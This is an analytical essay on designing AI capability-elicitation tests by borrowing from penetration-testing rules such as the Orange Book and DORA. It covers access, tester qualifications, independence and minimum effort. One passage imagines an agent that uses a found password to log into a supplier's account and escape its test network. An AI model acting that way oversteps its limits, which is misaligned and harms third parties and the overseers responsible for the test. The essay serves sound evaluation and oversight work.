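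Weissman also required the plan to state the attacker's position. The testers might play an outsider or an insider, and for systems with high security grades he considered authorised users who exceed their permissions the worst case. Testers can place their own code inside the system in "open box" testing, but can only send it inputs from outside in "closed box" testing.

The choice between open-box and closed-box testing depends on the system. Weissman considered open-box testing right for a general-purpose system such as UNIX, on which users run their own programs. A closed-box test suits a network device that holds its code in read-only memory and accepts no user programs.

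Testers now more often say "white box" and "black box", terms that Scarfone and colleagues use to indicate whether the tester can analyse the source code. Permission to read code is separate from permission to insert it, and AI developers can likewise let evaluators inspect a model's internal workings but not fine-tune it, or the reverse. A label such as "white-box access" is therefore too vague for an AI test, and the agreement should list each permission.

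### An access clause for AI tests

Most of these terms have a fairly direct AI equivalent:

| Term in a security test | Possible clause for an elicitation test |
|---|---|
| Target list | The developer identifies the model by a digital fingerprint of its weights, and lists its standing instructions, filters and settings. |
| Frozen copy | The developer changes none of these until the evaluators have delivered their results. |
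| Passage through firewalls | The developer supplies the version it plans to release and a second version without filters or trained refusals. |
| Open or closed box | The developer states whether evaluators may inspect the weights, copy them or fine-tune the model, and with how much data and computing power. |
| Authorised tools | The evaluators list the tools that the model may use, and may add others without the developer's consent if they stay within the network limits. |
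| Address ranges | The test machines can connect only to listed systems, whose owners have all consented in writing. |
| Evidence handling | The evaluators encrypt dangerous outputs, name the people who may read them and set a date for deletion. |
| Exclude list | The report names each excluded subject or technique, who excluded it and why. |
| Emergency contacts | The evaluators report a critical finding to the developer and the regulator at the same time. |
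| Network reset | The developer does not train on the test tasks or transcripts, and deletes its copies by an agreed date. |
| Signature | A senior manager at the developer and the lead evaluator sign before the first run. |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and changing any weight would almost certainly change the code. Evaluators who hold the weights can calculate it themselves. Those who reach the model over the internet must rely on the developer's word, unless an auditor can inspect the developer's servers. They can detect some changes by repeating the same tasks at intervals. Suppose they run 50 tasks five times each on the first day, and 40% of the 250 runs succeed. When they repeat the tasks a week later, chance alone could easily move the result by two or three percentage points, but a fall to 25% would suggest that something had changed.

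Evaluators need the release version of the model to test what a customer could get out of the product, and a version without safeguards to test what the model could do if those safeguards failed. SecureBio already asks developers for versions without safeguards. Weissman made a similar division for networks, where testers examined the components individually and then together.

Removing refusals can damage a model, particularly if the developer does it with hurried extra training. The evaluators should therefore give both the release version and the modified version harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the release version solves 60% of ordinary programming problems and the modified version only 45%, the modified version is a poor guide to what the model can do.

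The attacker's position should determine how much access evaluators get. If the risk scenario is that a state steals the weights, the thieves could fine-tune the model for months, so a test through a chat window would reveal very little about that risk. A chat window might be enough if the scenario involves an ordinary customer and the developer keeps the weights secure. Weissman's worst-case rule suggests giving evaluators the broadest access by default and making the developer justify anything less.

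Developers have a fair objection to handing over weights, because every extra copy could be stolen. Evaluators could instead work on the developer's own machines. Some developers might prefer to offer fine-tuning through an online service, where the evaluator uploads examples and the developer's software does the training. That protects the weights, but the service may not support the methods a thief would use. The clause should list the methods the service supports.

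Dangerous outputs are harder to handle than stolen data. A penetration tester can prove access to a database with a screenshot of its structure, without opening the records. A working recipe for a pathogen can't be verified this way, because the expert who judges whether it would work has to read it, and so does any auditor who checks that judgement. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing a harmless organism that requires similar skills, or by splitting a long answer between several graders. Both methods lose some information, because the harmless task may be easier and no single grader sees whether the steps fit together.

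A list of exclusions is useful only if the exclusions have consequences. FedRAMP's old rule is a good model because an omitted attack route could count against the provider. A similar rule for AI tests might require the developer to treat any excluded capability as untested in its risk assessment, and not to cite the evaluation as evidence that the capability was absent. Developers could still exclude subjects for good reasons, such as a law against handling certain materials.

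### Updates during the test

A developer may still be improving a model when outside evaluators begin work. If the developer produces a better version halfway through, the evaluators could start again, but they would never finish if updates came often enough. If they continue with the old version, their result will be sound, but it will apply to a model the developer no longer plans to release.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the old version available until the test ends and require a shorter test of the new one. The evaluators would choose a sample of tasks in advance and set a limit, such as a five-percentage-point increase in the success rate. A larger increase would trigger a full retest. The sample would have to be large enough to distinguish a five-point increase from chance variation. The shorter test could still miss an improvement in one narrow skill, so the developer should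 also disclose what it changed.

A developer that discovers a serious flaw in a public model during an evaluation should fix it immediately, even if the evaluators would prefer otherwise. If the evaluators are working on a private frozen copy, the developer can repair the public service and leave the copy alone. If they are testing the filters on the live service, the repair will change what they are testing, so they have to record when it was made and report the results from before and after it separately.

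### Agents that leave the agreed systems

Rules of engagement are written on the assumption that the people who might break them have read and signed them. In a test of an AI agent, the evaluators sign, but the agent chooses many of the actions. Suppose they ask it to break into a practice network of five machines. It finds a password that also opens a supplier's cloud account and logs in without the supplier's permission. A human tester would have time to check who owned the account, but an agent could log in within seconds.

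Evaluators should probably tell the agent to stay within the five machines, but it may misread or ignore the instruction. The instruction could also make a cautious model hold back from legitimate attacks on the practice network, which would lower its score. Technical limits are safer. If the test machines cannot connect to anything outside the list, the agent cannot use the supplier's password on outside systems.

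Those limits can also cause under-elicitation. A criminal's agent could search the internet for documentation and download attack tools, but an isolated agent could not. Evaluators can put copies of common tools and manuals inside the test network, but they cannot copy everything. Their report should state what the isolation removed, so that an auditor can check whether the misuse actor in the developer's risk scenario would have it.

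The halting rule must be more precise than in a test by humans. An agent might try to download a routine software package dozens of times in a run, and ending the run at the first attempt would make many tests useless. The network can block and log those attempts instead. A successful connection to an unlisted system is much more serious. It should automatically stop that run and any others with the same set-up, because they all have the same gap in the network barrier. Once the evaluators have closed the gap and told the owner of the affected system, the person who signed the rules can decide whether to resume.

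If the evaluators score the halted run as a failure, they may record that the agent could not break into the practice network, even though it had just escaped from it. They should report such runs separately and describe how the agent escaped, since that may be better evidence of its abilities than anything it did on the five machines.

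## Tester qualifications and independence

Two teams with the same access to the same system can get very different results, so many security standards also set requirements for the testers. They define a competent tester in three ways: by personal credentials and years of experience, by references from past tests, and by accreditation, in which an outside body inspects the testing firm and adds it to a list of approved suppliers.

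Certificates, experience, references and accreditation are all indirect signs of skill. Some certificates require only a multiple-choice exam, while others require candidates to break into practice machines. Years of experience are easy to check against an employment record, but a tester may have spent them running the same scanner. References show that earlier clients hired the firm, but the firm chooses which clients to name. If Herzog is right that clients cannot see what the expert sees, some of them will recommend testers who did a poor job. Accreditation saves each client from repeating the same checks, but an accredited firm can still send its weakest staff.

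Britain's main schemes combine these methods. CREST, a non-profit industry body, accredits testing firms and sets exams for individual testers. CBEST, the Bank of England's scheme for threat-led tests, accepts only CREST-accredited providers, according to *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026) by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. Under CHECK, the NCSC approves the firm, and a team leader with a recognised qualification must run each test.

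### DORA's requirements for testers

The EU's DORA regulation requires financial firms to use testers "of the highest suitability and reputability" for threat-led tests, a standard that two auditors could easily apply differently. The testers also need specific expertise, insurance against misconduct and negligence, and an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the work.

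DORA lets testers follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework instead of obtaining formal certification, but it does not name any such code or framework. In June 2024, somebody asked the European supervisors whether testers without certificates would qualify if they followed industry standards such as NIST's. *DORA 100*, an entry in the list of questions from EIOPA, the EU insurance regulator, gives the status as "Rejected", which leaves the point open. Austria has no accreditation of its own for testers who carry out DORA's more routine tests, according to *DORA*, a guidance page from the FMA, the country's financial regulator.

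The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the technical standard for threat-led tests, gives the exact numbers. It covers both the testers and the threat intelligence provider, a separate team that studies likely attackers and proposes attack scenarios.

| Minimum | Threat intelligence provider | External testers | Internal testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5 years in threat intelligence | 5 years in penetration and red-team testing | A test lead; no number of years |
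| Other team members | 1, with 2 years | 2, with 2 years each | 2; no number of years |
| Team's past assignments, combined | 3 | 5 | No number |
| References from the firm | 3 | 5 | None |
| Length of employment | No minimum | No minimum | 12 months at the financial firm or its group's IT provider |

An auditor can check most of these requirements from CVs and contracts. The rule on past assignments is less clear, because it sets a combined total for the team. A team could meet it with a manager who worked on all five assignments and two testers who worked on none. If three people worked together on the same two tests, one auditor might count two assignments and another six. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025), which repeats these numbers for TIBER-EU tests, asks the threat intelligence team for three "different" assignments but does not use that word for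 the testers.

In exceptional circumstances, a financial firm may hire an external team that does not meet one or more of the minimums, if the firm takes measures against the added risk and records them. The firm must show the authority its evidence before signing a contract. It cannot hire the testers if the authority considers them unqualified or does not accept that the circumstances are exceptional.

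Internal testers need the authority's approval. The authority must consider the minimums for external testers and verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence provider must still be external to the firm. The firm has to train its internal testers and disclose in the test report that it used them.

Under DORA, a firm that uses internal testers must bring in external ones every three tests, and a mixed team counts as internal. With one test every three years, a fully external team might test the firm only once in nine years. Significant banks may use only external testers.

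The ECB's *TIBER-EU Services Procurement Guidelines published* announced an earlier set of guidelines that expected more specialised experience than the current minimums, which also count ordinary penetration tests. The chapter *Red team providers* asked for five references from intelligence-led red-team tests and expected the manager to have spent three years running such tests in financial services. It also required background checks on every tester. The guidelines warned clients not to rely on certificates alone and advised them to find out what the testers knew by talking to them.

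### Experience from outside the EU

A shortage of testers probably explains part of this relaxation. The MFSA quotes a 2024 report by the European supervisors, in which most respondents to a consultation found the proposed requirements too strict for the number of providers available. It also cites a Bank of Italy paper from May 2026 that found a shortage of skilled professionals and a concentrated market in Italy.

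Since compulsory tests under DORA are new, few testers can have much experience of them. The MFSA therefore considered whether experience under four foreign schemes should count: CBEST in Britain, I-CRT in Canada, iCAST in Hong Kong and AASE in Singapore. It compared each scheme with TIBER-EU on about twenty steps and documents, such as the test plan and the replay of the attack afterwards. CBEST and I-CRT matched TIBER-EU most closely, largely because a regulator leads or oversees the test.

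The MFSA concluded that testers can offer experience under any of the four schemes as supporting evidence, but that firms and authorities must still judge each case. This is sensible, although the comparison measured how similar the schemes' procedures are, which is only loosely related to testers' skill. A tester who breached a bank's systems in Singapore without a regulator in the meetings probably used much the same skills as one who did so in London.

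A regulator's presence makes a reference easier to trust, since somebody other than the client and the testing firm saw the work. Likewise, an AI evaluator could cite an evaluation that a government institute observed as a stronger reference than one that only the developer knew about.

### Whether credentials predict results

In its regulation, the European Commission cites no study showing that a manager with five years of experience gets better results than one with three. The ECB justifies its strict requirements mainly as protection for the financial firm. The attacks run on live systems, where an inexperienced tester could interrupt a service or corrupt data. That reason is weaker for AI models, because evaluators can usually work on a copy, so a poor team is more likely to miss a capability than to break something.

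To learn whether credentials predict results, researchers would have to have teams with different backgrounds attack identical copies of one system. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment with code review, hiring 30 developers to look for flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

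This experiment is weak evidence for judging a red team, because reading the code of a small application is very different from spending weeks inside a bank's network, where experience may matter much more. But it gives some reason to doubt that years of work are a good measure of skill. Since even the best reviewer missed something, adding a second reviewer might help more than hiring a more senior one.

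AI institutes could run a better experiment fairly cheaply by giving ten teams the same model, tasks, time and computing budget, then comparing the teams' scores with their qualifications. The same experiment isn't possible in penetration testing of a bank, because nobody can make ten copies of its live network and staff.

### When the tested company pays

Skilled testers can still have reasons to be lenient. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates its product. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that vendors would look for the laboratory most likely to go easy on them, perhaps because it asked fewer questions or finished sooner. A laboratory that failed many products could expect to lose customers.

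Licensing is meant to counter a laboratory's wish to please its customers, as Anderson acknowledged. The threat of losing the official approval a laboratory needs should outweigh that wish. The threat works only if somebody detects lenient evaluations and is willing to withdraw a licence.

A national certification body also reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Its staff can see whether the laboratory skipped a required step. If the laboratory found no weaknesses, they will have more trouble telling whether it searched hard, unless its report records the effort.

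The ECB "highly" recommends a new provider for every TIBER-EU test, because a different firm brings a fresh outlook and different methods. Changing providers should also help independence, since a provider that expects no repeat business has less to gain from pleasing the client. But the provider still has a reason to keep the client happy, because it needs references to win its next test. DORA's technical standard requires five of them as proof of competence.

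The ECB also bars firms from testing a client if they have sold it other IT or security services that create a conflict of interest. A client that wants to hire a former supplier must prove conclusively, together with the supplier, that any conflict has ended. If they don't, the authority's test manager can object. The client pays the testers, but it cannot hire them over the authority's objection.

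Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their emissions. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show which one mattered most.

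### Qualifications for AI evaluators

Elicitation requires machine-learning skill and knowledge of the subject being tested, and few people have both. In a biology test, an engineer knows how to fine-tune the model and give it useful tools, while a virologist can tell whether the model's laboratory plan would work. Without a virologist, a team might accept a plausible plan that contains a fatal error. It might also record a refusal as a lack of knowledge if it has no engineer.

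A qualification rule should therefore apply to the team, as the binding part of the EU Code's rule already does. To be auditable, the rule could require at least one named person for each kind of skill and state what that person must do. For example, the subject expert might have to approve every task and grade a fixed share of the answers. Otherwise a developer could list a prominent expert as an evaluator and never consult them.

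Several clauses from the financial rules could work for AI now, because they demand evidence and exclude almost nobody:

- The evaluators give the regulator a CV for each team member and keep a record of who did which part of the work. Names can stay out of the published report.
- The regulator sees the evidence of competence before the developer signs the contract, and can object.
- The team cannot replace a key member during the test without the regulator's agreement. This makes it harder to win the contract with senior staff and then send juniors.
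- Each evaluator discloses past work for the developer and any shares in it or its competitors.

DORA's numbers would transfer badly to AI elicitation. At the end of 2021, ChatGPT did not exist and few people were building agents from language models, so a requirement of five years' experience in eliciting such agents would leave almost nobody to hire at the end of 2026. If the rule counted any work in machine learning, it would admit many people who had never tried to draw out a hidden capability.

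Five references would also be a high barrier, since only a few companies develop the most advanced models and a new evaluator may have worked for just one of them. Compulsory certificates would be premature because an exam on elicitation written in 2024 would already test outdated methods. A degree requirement like the Orange Book's could exclude self-taught engineers who are very good at the work. Banning anyone who had ever worked for the developer would remove some of the people who know its models best. Requiring disclosure and a waiting period, perhaps of one year, would exclude fewer of them.

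A practical test could replace most of these requirements. Password-locked models, which METR suggested using to test evaluators, would make a good exam for the engineers. For example, an examiner might have a model that scores 60% unlocked and 15% locked. Candidates would get the locked version, ten working days and a fixed computing budget, and would pass if they raised its score to at least 55%. The subject experts could grade a set of model answers in which the examiner had planted errors.

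Anyone could take such an exam, with or without a degree, and two auditors would agree on who had passed. But an artificial lock may be easier to remove than whatever holds back a real model. Candidates could also learn to beat one kind of lock without getting better at elicitation, so the examiner would need to change the locks and tasks regularly.

### Developers that test their own models

A developer's own engineers know how the company trained the model, already have its best tools and can use far more computing power than most outsiders. They may well get more out of a model in a week than a visiting team could in a month. A rule like the one for significant banks, which permits only external testers, could therefore make elicitation worse.

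It would be better to require both an internal and an outside team. The internal team could do the main elicitation work and give its methods to the outside team, which would try to improve on the result. DORA's rule that a mixed team counts as internal is worth copying, because it stops a company from adding one outsider and calling the test external. The evaluators should have a separate line of reporting from the managers who decide on the model's release, and no part of their pay should depend on the release date.

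Other clauses on internal testers are less useful. Requiring twelve months of prior employment would bar a new employee who had just spent five years evaluating models at a government institute. Requiring external testers once every three tests would be easy to manipulate, since a company could schedule the external test for a minor update. Requiring them for each major new model would be safer, but the rule would have to define "major", perhaps by the amount of computing power used in training.

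Anderson's criticism applies even to outside AI evaluators that refuse money from developers, because they still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. An evaluator that publishes a damaging result may not get access to the next model, and without access it has little to publish. Central payment, as in Gujarat, would not remove this pressure. The regulator would also have to guarantee access, or at least require a developer to explain why it stopped working with an evaluator.

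Random assignment would be difficult with so few evaluators, especially in biology, where only a few groups may have the right expertise. A simpler version would let the developer nominate three qualified teams and have the regulator pick one. The developer could still leave out the strictest team, so the regulator should be able to add one.

Repeat checks would be easier for AI than they were for pollution, because a frozen model stays the same while a chimney's emissions change from day to day. A regulator could randomly choose 20 tasks that the model failed in the first team's tests and give a second team two days on each. If the second team got the model to complete eight of them, the first team would have to explain what it had missed.

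## Minimum staffing, hours and elapsed time

Even a skilled and independent team will find little if it has only three days. To prevent this, security standards set a minimum number of testers, hours at the machine or weeks of testing. These figures measure different things. Three people working for one week and one person working for three weeks both use 15 person-days, but the team can divide up the specialist work, while the person working alone has longer to notice a mistake and try something else.

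### The Orange Book's hours

The most detailed early figures come from the Department of Defense's *A Guideline on Security Testing*, a section of the Orange Book. The Orange Book sorted systems into divisions, from D (minimal protection) up to A (a formally verified design), and the guideline gives figures for the top three:

| | Division C | Division B | Division A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum team | 2 people with bachelor's degrees | 2 with bachelor's degrees, 1 with a master's | 1 with a bachelor's degree, 2 with master's |
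| Members who have tested another system | None required | 1 | 2 |
| Attacks the team designs itself | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Elapsed time | 1 to 3 months | 2 to 4 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Hands-on testing | 20 hours | 30 hours per member | 50 hours per member |

All degrees had to be in computer science or an equivalent. Every team member also had to complete the developer's course on the system's internals. In Division A, at least one member had to have shown that they could write software as complex as a device driver for the system.

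The guideline uses "shall" throughout, but according to its introduction, the figures indicate how much testing the department's Computer Security Center did in its own evaluations, and other organisations "may find this section useful for planning purposes". An outside laboratory that tested for ten hours would have done less than the Center did, but it would not have broken a rule.

Division A requires surprisingly few hands-on hours, 50 from each of three people, or 150 in total. Three people working full-time for the minimum of three months would have about 1,500 hours, so they had to spend only a tenth of their time at the machine. They could spend the rest studying the vendor's complete design documents and source code and asking its staff detailed questions, since the Department of Defense (1985) required vendors to make all of these available.

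A team could also meet the minimum with little original work, because time spent rerunning the developer's own tests counts toward it. The guideline limits this by requiring a certain number of self-designed attacks, but it does not define how different two attacks must be, so 25 variations on one idea might count as 25 attacks.

The wording for Division C is a smaller problem. The guideline specifies 30 and 50 hours "per team member" in the higher divisions, but 20 hours in Division C without the phrase "per team member". This most naturally means 20 hours for the whole team, though an auditor who knew the other two rules might expect 20 from each person.

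The guideline gives no reason for any of these figures, so readers can't tell whether 50 hours is still enough or ever was. The Orange Book, by contrast, explains why it treats a covert channel, a hidden route by which one program can leak information to another, as fast if it carries more than 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, so when terminals became faster, readers could see that the figure needed revising. An AI rule that sets a minimum should therefore state where the number came from.

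### How the evaluations went

*If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* is a retrospective on these evaluations by Schaefer, the Center's former chief scientist. The Center evaluated products free of charge. It hired young computer science graduates to do much of the work, and vendors complained that the evaluators knew less than the engineers whose products they were judging. Experienced people were scarce, and many preferred building systems to evaluating someone else's.

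The worst delays came from disputes over what the Orange Book meant. Its writers often disagreed about their own wording. The Center began to treat its interpretations as a kind of case law, and each one took weeks, months or even years. Interpretations also tended to add requirements, which staff called "criteria creep". Evaluators had little guidance on when they had checked enough, and Schaefer had to push senior managers to end the deadlock in at least two evaluations. Some evaluations took so long that the hardware became obsolete and the vendor abandoned the product.

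These are the memories of one insider, Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book. They suggest that the minimum hours addressed a fairly small part of the problem, because a six-month limit on testing did little for a vendor that then waited a year for an interpretation. Schaefer thinks that uncertainty about cost and time drove vendors out of the programme.

The same thing could happen in AI. A rule might require 30 days of elicitation, and the developer and the regulator could then spend half a year arguing over which of the model's failures were spurious. The rule should give the regulator a deadline for settling these disputes and apply any new interpretation only to later tests.

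### Four people for six months

Weissman puts the optimum effort at four people for no more than six months, or 24 person-months, which is much more than the Orange Book's hands-on minimum. He considers teams of about four most productive and found that their productivity falls after about six months. Penetration testing is intense, detailed work that burns people out unless managers rotate them.

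His model plan divides 24 person-months into four parts: 4 for thinking up possible flaws, 8 for checking whether they are real, 4 for working out their general causes and helping the vendor repair them, and 8 for management, training and wrapping up. A minimum in person-days therefore needs a definition of which activities count. If two contracts both promise 24 person-months but only one counts management, training and wrapping up, the other buys 24 person-months of technical work instead of 16, which is 50% more.

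The six-month limit comes from the testers' stamina, so reaching it does not mean that the system has run out of flaws. Weissman quotes a 1976 study of an IBM operating system in which testers found more than twenty weaknesses in under ten hours of work. They kept finding about one per tester per hour, and only the time available limited the total. At a steady rate like that, doubling the hours would roughly double the number of flaws found, and no number of hours would be a natural minimum. Modern systems are much harder to break, so the rate would not carry over, but an evaluator can measure the rate for any system by recording the time of each finding.

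PTES leaves the time estimate to the tester, who relies on experience or, lacking that, on emails and scan logs from similar jobs. The tester then adds 20% for interruptions, such as a network failure or a serious finding that requires several meetings with managers. PTES calls charging for unused time "extremely unethical", so the tester should spend any spare time on something useful, such as retrying a weakness they could not exploit earlier.

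A similar allowance would suit AI tests, because model servers fail and test environments contain bugs. A plan for 40 engineer-days might reserve 48. If nothing goes wrong, the evaluators can spend the extra eight days on the tasks that the model came closest to solving. PTES's warning against a flat price per target also applies, because a flat price per task would reward evaluators for hurrying through the hard tasks, where elicitation makes the most difference.

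### Twelve weeks for a bank

The European Commission's technical standard under DORA requires the active attack phase of a threat-led test to last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the firm's size or the scope of the test calls for it. This excludes the preparatory research on likely attackers, which typically takes about four weeks. The testers must carry out at least three attack scenarios, either one after another or at the same time. The phase ends when the testers, the threat intelligence provider, the firm's control team and the authority's test managers all agree.

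Unlike the Orange Book, the regulation gives a reason for its number. Experience with TIBER-EU had shown that testers needed this long to go through every stage of an attack and reach the agreed targets.

Calendar time makes sense for a secret attack on a live bank, because the testers may have to wait days for an employee to open a deceptive email, and moving too quickly could expose them. But 12 weeks could contain very different amounts of work. The smallest permitted external team has three members, who would put in 180 person-days if they all worked full-time. If they worked only on Mondays, they would put in 36, and the test would still last 12 weeks. The authority's managers could object, because they approve the test plan and receive a progress report every week. Without that supervision, the 12-week minimum would do little to ensure that the team puts in enough work.

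The European Commission also had to decide which days count towards the 12 weeks. If serious problems arise during a test, the firm may, as a last resort and with the authority's approval, continue it as an exercise in which attackers and defenders work together. Those days count, even though the defenders know about the attack. The same article lets the firm suspend a test but does not state whether the suspended days count. An AI rule should specify in advance how to treat such days, for example by excluding any day on which the evaluators could not run the model.

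Testing a model quickly does not make it more likely to detect the testing, and evaluators can run thousands of attempts in parallel in one afternoon. They still need calendar time to read the transcripts, work out why the model failed, build a better tool or collect training data, and run the tasks again. The EU Code's example of 20 business days is useful because it allows time for this work, but a single part-time engineer could meet that figure.

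### Fixed-time certification

Some schemes fix the amount of work before the evaluation starts, mainly to keep it affordable. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has run one since 2008, called Certification de sécurité de premier niveau (CSPN, "first-level security certification"). Germany has a similar scheme called BSZ. According to ANSSI's *Certification de sécurité de premier niveau des produits des technologies de l'information* (2023), an approved laboratory normally spends 25 person-days on a product within eight weeks. It spends another 10 person-days if the product's essential security functions rely on cryptography.

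During those weeks the laboratory works in what ANSSI calls tunnel mode. The company that ordered the evaluation can't contact the laboratory unless the laboratory asks, can't update the product and doesn't see results until ANSSI has approved them. These rules keep meetings and arguments from taking up the 25 days. An AI developer could accept similar terms, although outside evaluators would probably need more help from its engineers.

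The agency or the laboratory can propose more or less time, as long as the total is between 15 and 60 person-days. A laboratory must justify its proposal. Acceptable reasons include a difficult installation, many security functions, an earlier evaluation of the same product or access to the source code.

ANSSI has adjusted these figures over the years. The basic workload was 20 person-days when the trial phase began in 2008. The agency raised it to 25 when the trial ended in 2011 and made it flexible in 2018. *Méthodologie pour l'évaluation logicielle d'automates programmables industriels* (2022) then set 50 person-days, plus 10 for cryptography, for the controllers that run industrial machinery. In January 2023 the agency raised the upper limit for all products to match that total of 60. AI regulators could likewise start with a provisional minimum, use it for a few years and then set separate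 figures for different kinds of test.

A fixed testing time works best when evaluators already know what a competent test involves. ANSSI refuses to certify technologies for which it has no established knowledge of attacks and defences. For example, its laboratories will not assess how well an intrusion detector or vulnerability scanner works, although they check whether such a function makes the product easier to attack. Elicitation for a new kind of AI agent might not meet this condition either, because nobody yet knows how long a competent attempt takes.

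The European standard EN 17640, published as CEN's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), lets other schemes build their own fixed-time evaluations. It describes each evaluation task and leaves the number of days to whoever runs the scheme, who must first study the risks in that industry. It requires penetration testing only at the highest of its three assurance levels.

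According to a note in the standard, fixed-time evaluation is unlikely to work against attackers of moderate or high strength. To match them, evaluators would probably need detailed documentation of every product, which a quick scheme is designed not to require. For AI, a fixed number of days might be enough for a test that represents an amateur with a chatbot, but it would poorly represent a state agency that has stolen the weights and can work on them for a year.

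Smartcard evaluation does deal with strong attackers, but its figures are looser. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers tests at the Common Criteria's highest level of vulnerability analysis. It states that no rigid rule is possible, but suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip and one to three for a product built on an already certified chip. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it explains why to the certification body. ENISA published the document as a draft with no legal force, although the European Commission had adopted an earlier version in 2024.

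The laboratory does not have to spend as long as a real attacker would. If it has measured how an attack progresses, it can extrapolate to one that would take more than four months, but it cannot rely on intuition or a lucky success. The developer may challenge the extrapolation, and the laboratory then has to do more testing. ENISA requires the laboratory to account for this extra testing separately from the planned workload, so that it does not replace other attacks. The same rule would be valuable in AI testing, where a developer could otherwise use up the evaluators' time by disputing their first worrying result.

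The next table converts these figures into person-days, assuming eight-hour days and 20 working days a month.

| Scheme | Figure | Person-days | What it counts | Room to do less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, Division A | 50 hours each for 3 people | 19 | Hands-on tests | It describes the Center's practice |
| Weissman | 4 people for 6 months | 480 | The whole project, including management | It is advice |
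| CSPN, ordinary product | 25 person-days in 8 weeks | 25, or 35 with cryptography | The whole evaluation | Down to 15, with reasons |
| CSPN, industrial controller | 50 person-days | 50, or 60 with cryptography | The whole evaluation, without physical attacks | Down to 15, with reasons |
| New smartcard chip | About 3 person-months | 60 | Testing after the vulnerability analysis | With reasons |
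| DORA | 12 weeks | None stated | Calendar time of the attack phase | None |

The figures range from 19 to 480 partly because they include different things. But the range also shows how little agreement there is on how much effort is enough, even after forty years of practice. The 1976 study that Weissman quotes suggests that extra hours can uncover more flaws, but it does not show how many are enough.

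### When the minimum becomes the usual amount

A minimum is easy to audit because it measures what went into the test. Two auditors with the time sheets will agree on whether the evaluators worked for 25 days, but the time sheets do not show whether those days were well spent. A team that finishes good work in 15 days also has to fill another ten to meet the minimum.

Companies that compete on price have a reason to offer exactly the minimum. If a rule requires 25 engineer-days, an evaluator that quotes 60 will look expensive, even to a developer that wants a good test. A low minimum could therefore reduce the average effort while raising the effort of the worst tests.

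The Orange Book led some buyers to do the opposite. Schaefer recalls that many government contracts required the top grade, A1, for systems that needed only B1, because the customers wanted the best that money could buy. One customer asked for A2, which did not exist, so that its system would not become obsolete. These buyers wanted a high grade to protect themselves, whereas an AI developer pays for a test of its own product.

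Several rules could weaken the tendency to do only the minimum. The regulator could set the number separately for each test, as ANSSI does when it reviews an application, so that there is no single figure for everybody to quote. It could also keep the power to demand more work, as ANSSI can if it finds a laboratory's report insufficient, even when the laboratory has used all its days. Publishing the effort behind every test would help too, because a developer that always stopped at the minimum would then look worse than one that usually doubled it.

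### Units for AI elicitation

Person-days cover only part of the effort in an elicitation test. A model also uses computing power, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. An AI rule would need several units:

| Unit | What it buys | What an auditor could check | How to meet it without much real effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer-days | Diagnosis of failures and better methods | Time sheets, compared with dated changes to code and prompts | Assign beginners, or count meetings |
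| Attempts per task | A chance for rare successes to appear | The number of complete runs in the logs | Repeat a set-up that cannot work |
| Tokens per attempt | Time for the model to work on a long task | The limit in the settings and the amount used | Let the model go round in circles |
| Fine-tuning runs | Abilities that prompting does not reach | Training data, settings and the score after each run | Train on poor data, or repeat one run with tiny changes |
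| Days of access | Time for outsiders to find problems and try again | The dates of the first and last successful runs | Offer a slow or unreliable connection |

The units have different weaknesses, as the last column shows, so a rule that sets minimums in several units is harder to evade than a rule that uses only one. A developer could fill a million tokens with useless repetition, but would find it harder to also explain what the engineers learned from each failure.

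Engineering time and tokens can partly replace one another. A hacking test with 40 tasks, 10 attempts per task and 5 million tokens per attempt would use 2 billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at $5 per million. Sixty engineer-days at $800 a day would cost $48,000. Cutting a few days of labour would pay for many more attempts, but if the model keeps failing because of a badly designed tool, one day of an engineer's time may help more than a thousand attempts.

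Minimums set in tokens will go out of date quickly, because a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same task or may make good use of far more. Money is a better unit in this respect. If prices fall, a fixed budget buys more computing, for attackers as well as testers. METR's rule of spending at least twice the cost of human labour also adjusts to the length of each task. A developer that owns its computers could report a very high or low internal cost, so the rule should use the price that outside customers pay.

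### What extra attempts achieve

Extra attempts help a lot at first and then stop helping. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The model has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 tasks on any attempt, a 5% chance on each of another 40, and no chance on the last 30 with its current tools. The expected number of tasks it solves at least once would be:

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|
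| 1 | 17 |
| 10 | 46 |
| 100 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 70 |

Two competent evaluators using the same model and prompts would report different scores if one made a single attempt per task (17%) and the other made 100 (70%). The score stays at 70% beyond 100 attempts, and only a different method, such as fine-tuning or a better tool, could raise it.

Whether the 70% matters depends on the attacker. Somebody trying to break into a server can make 100 attempts and will know when one has worked. But checking a single answer about making a pathogen might take weeks of laboratory work, and a person following such instructions could not tell which of 100 answers to trust, so the success rate on a single attempt may be the better measure. A rule on attempts should therefore account for the time and effort the misuse actor would need to recognise a success.

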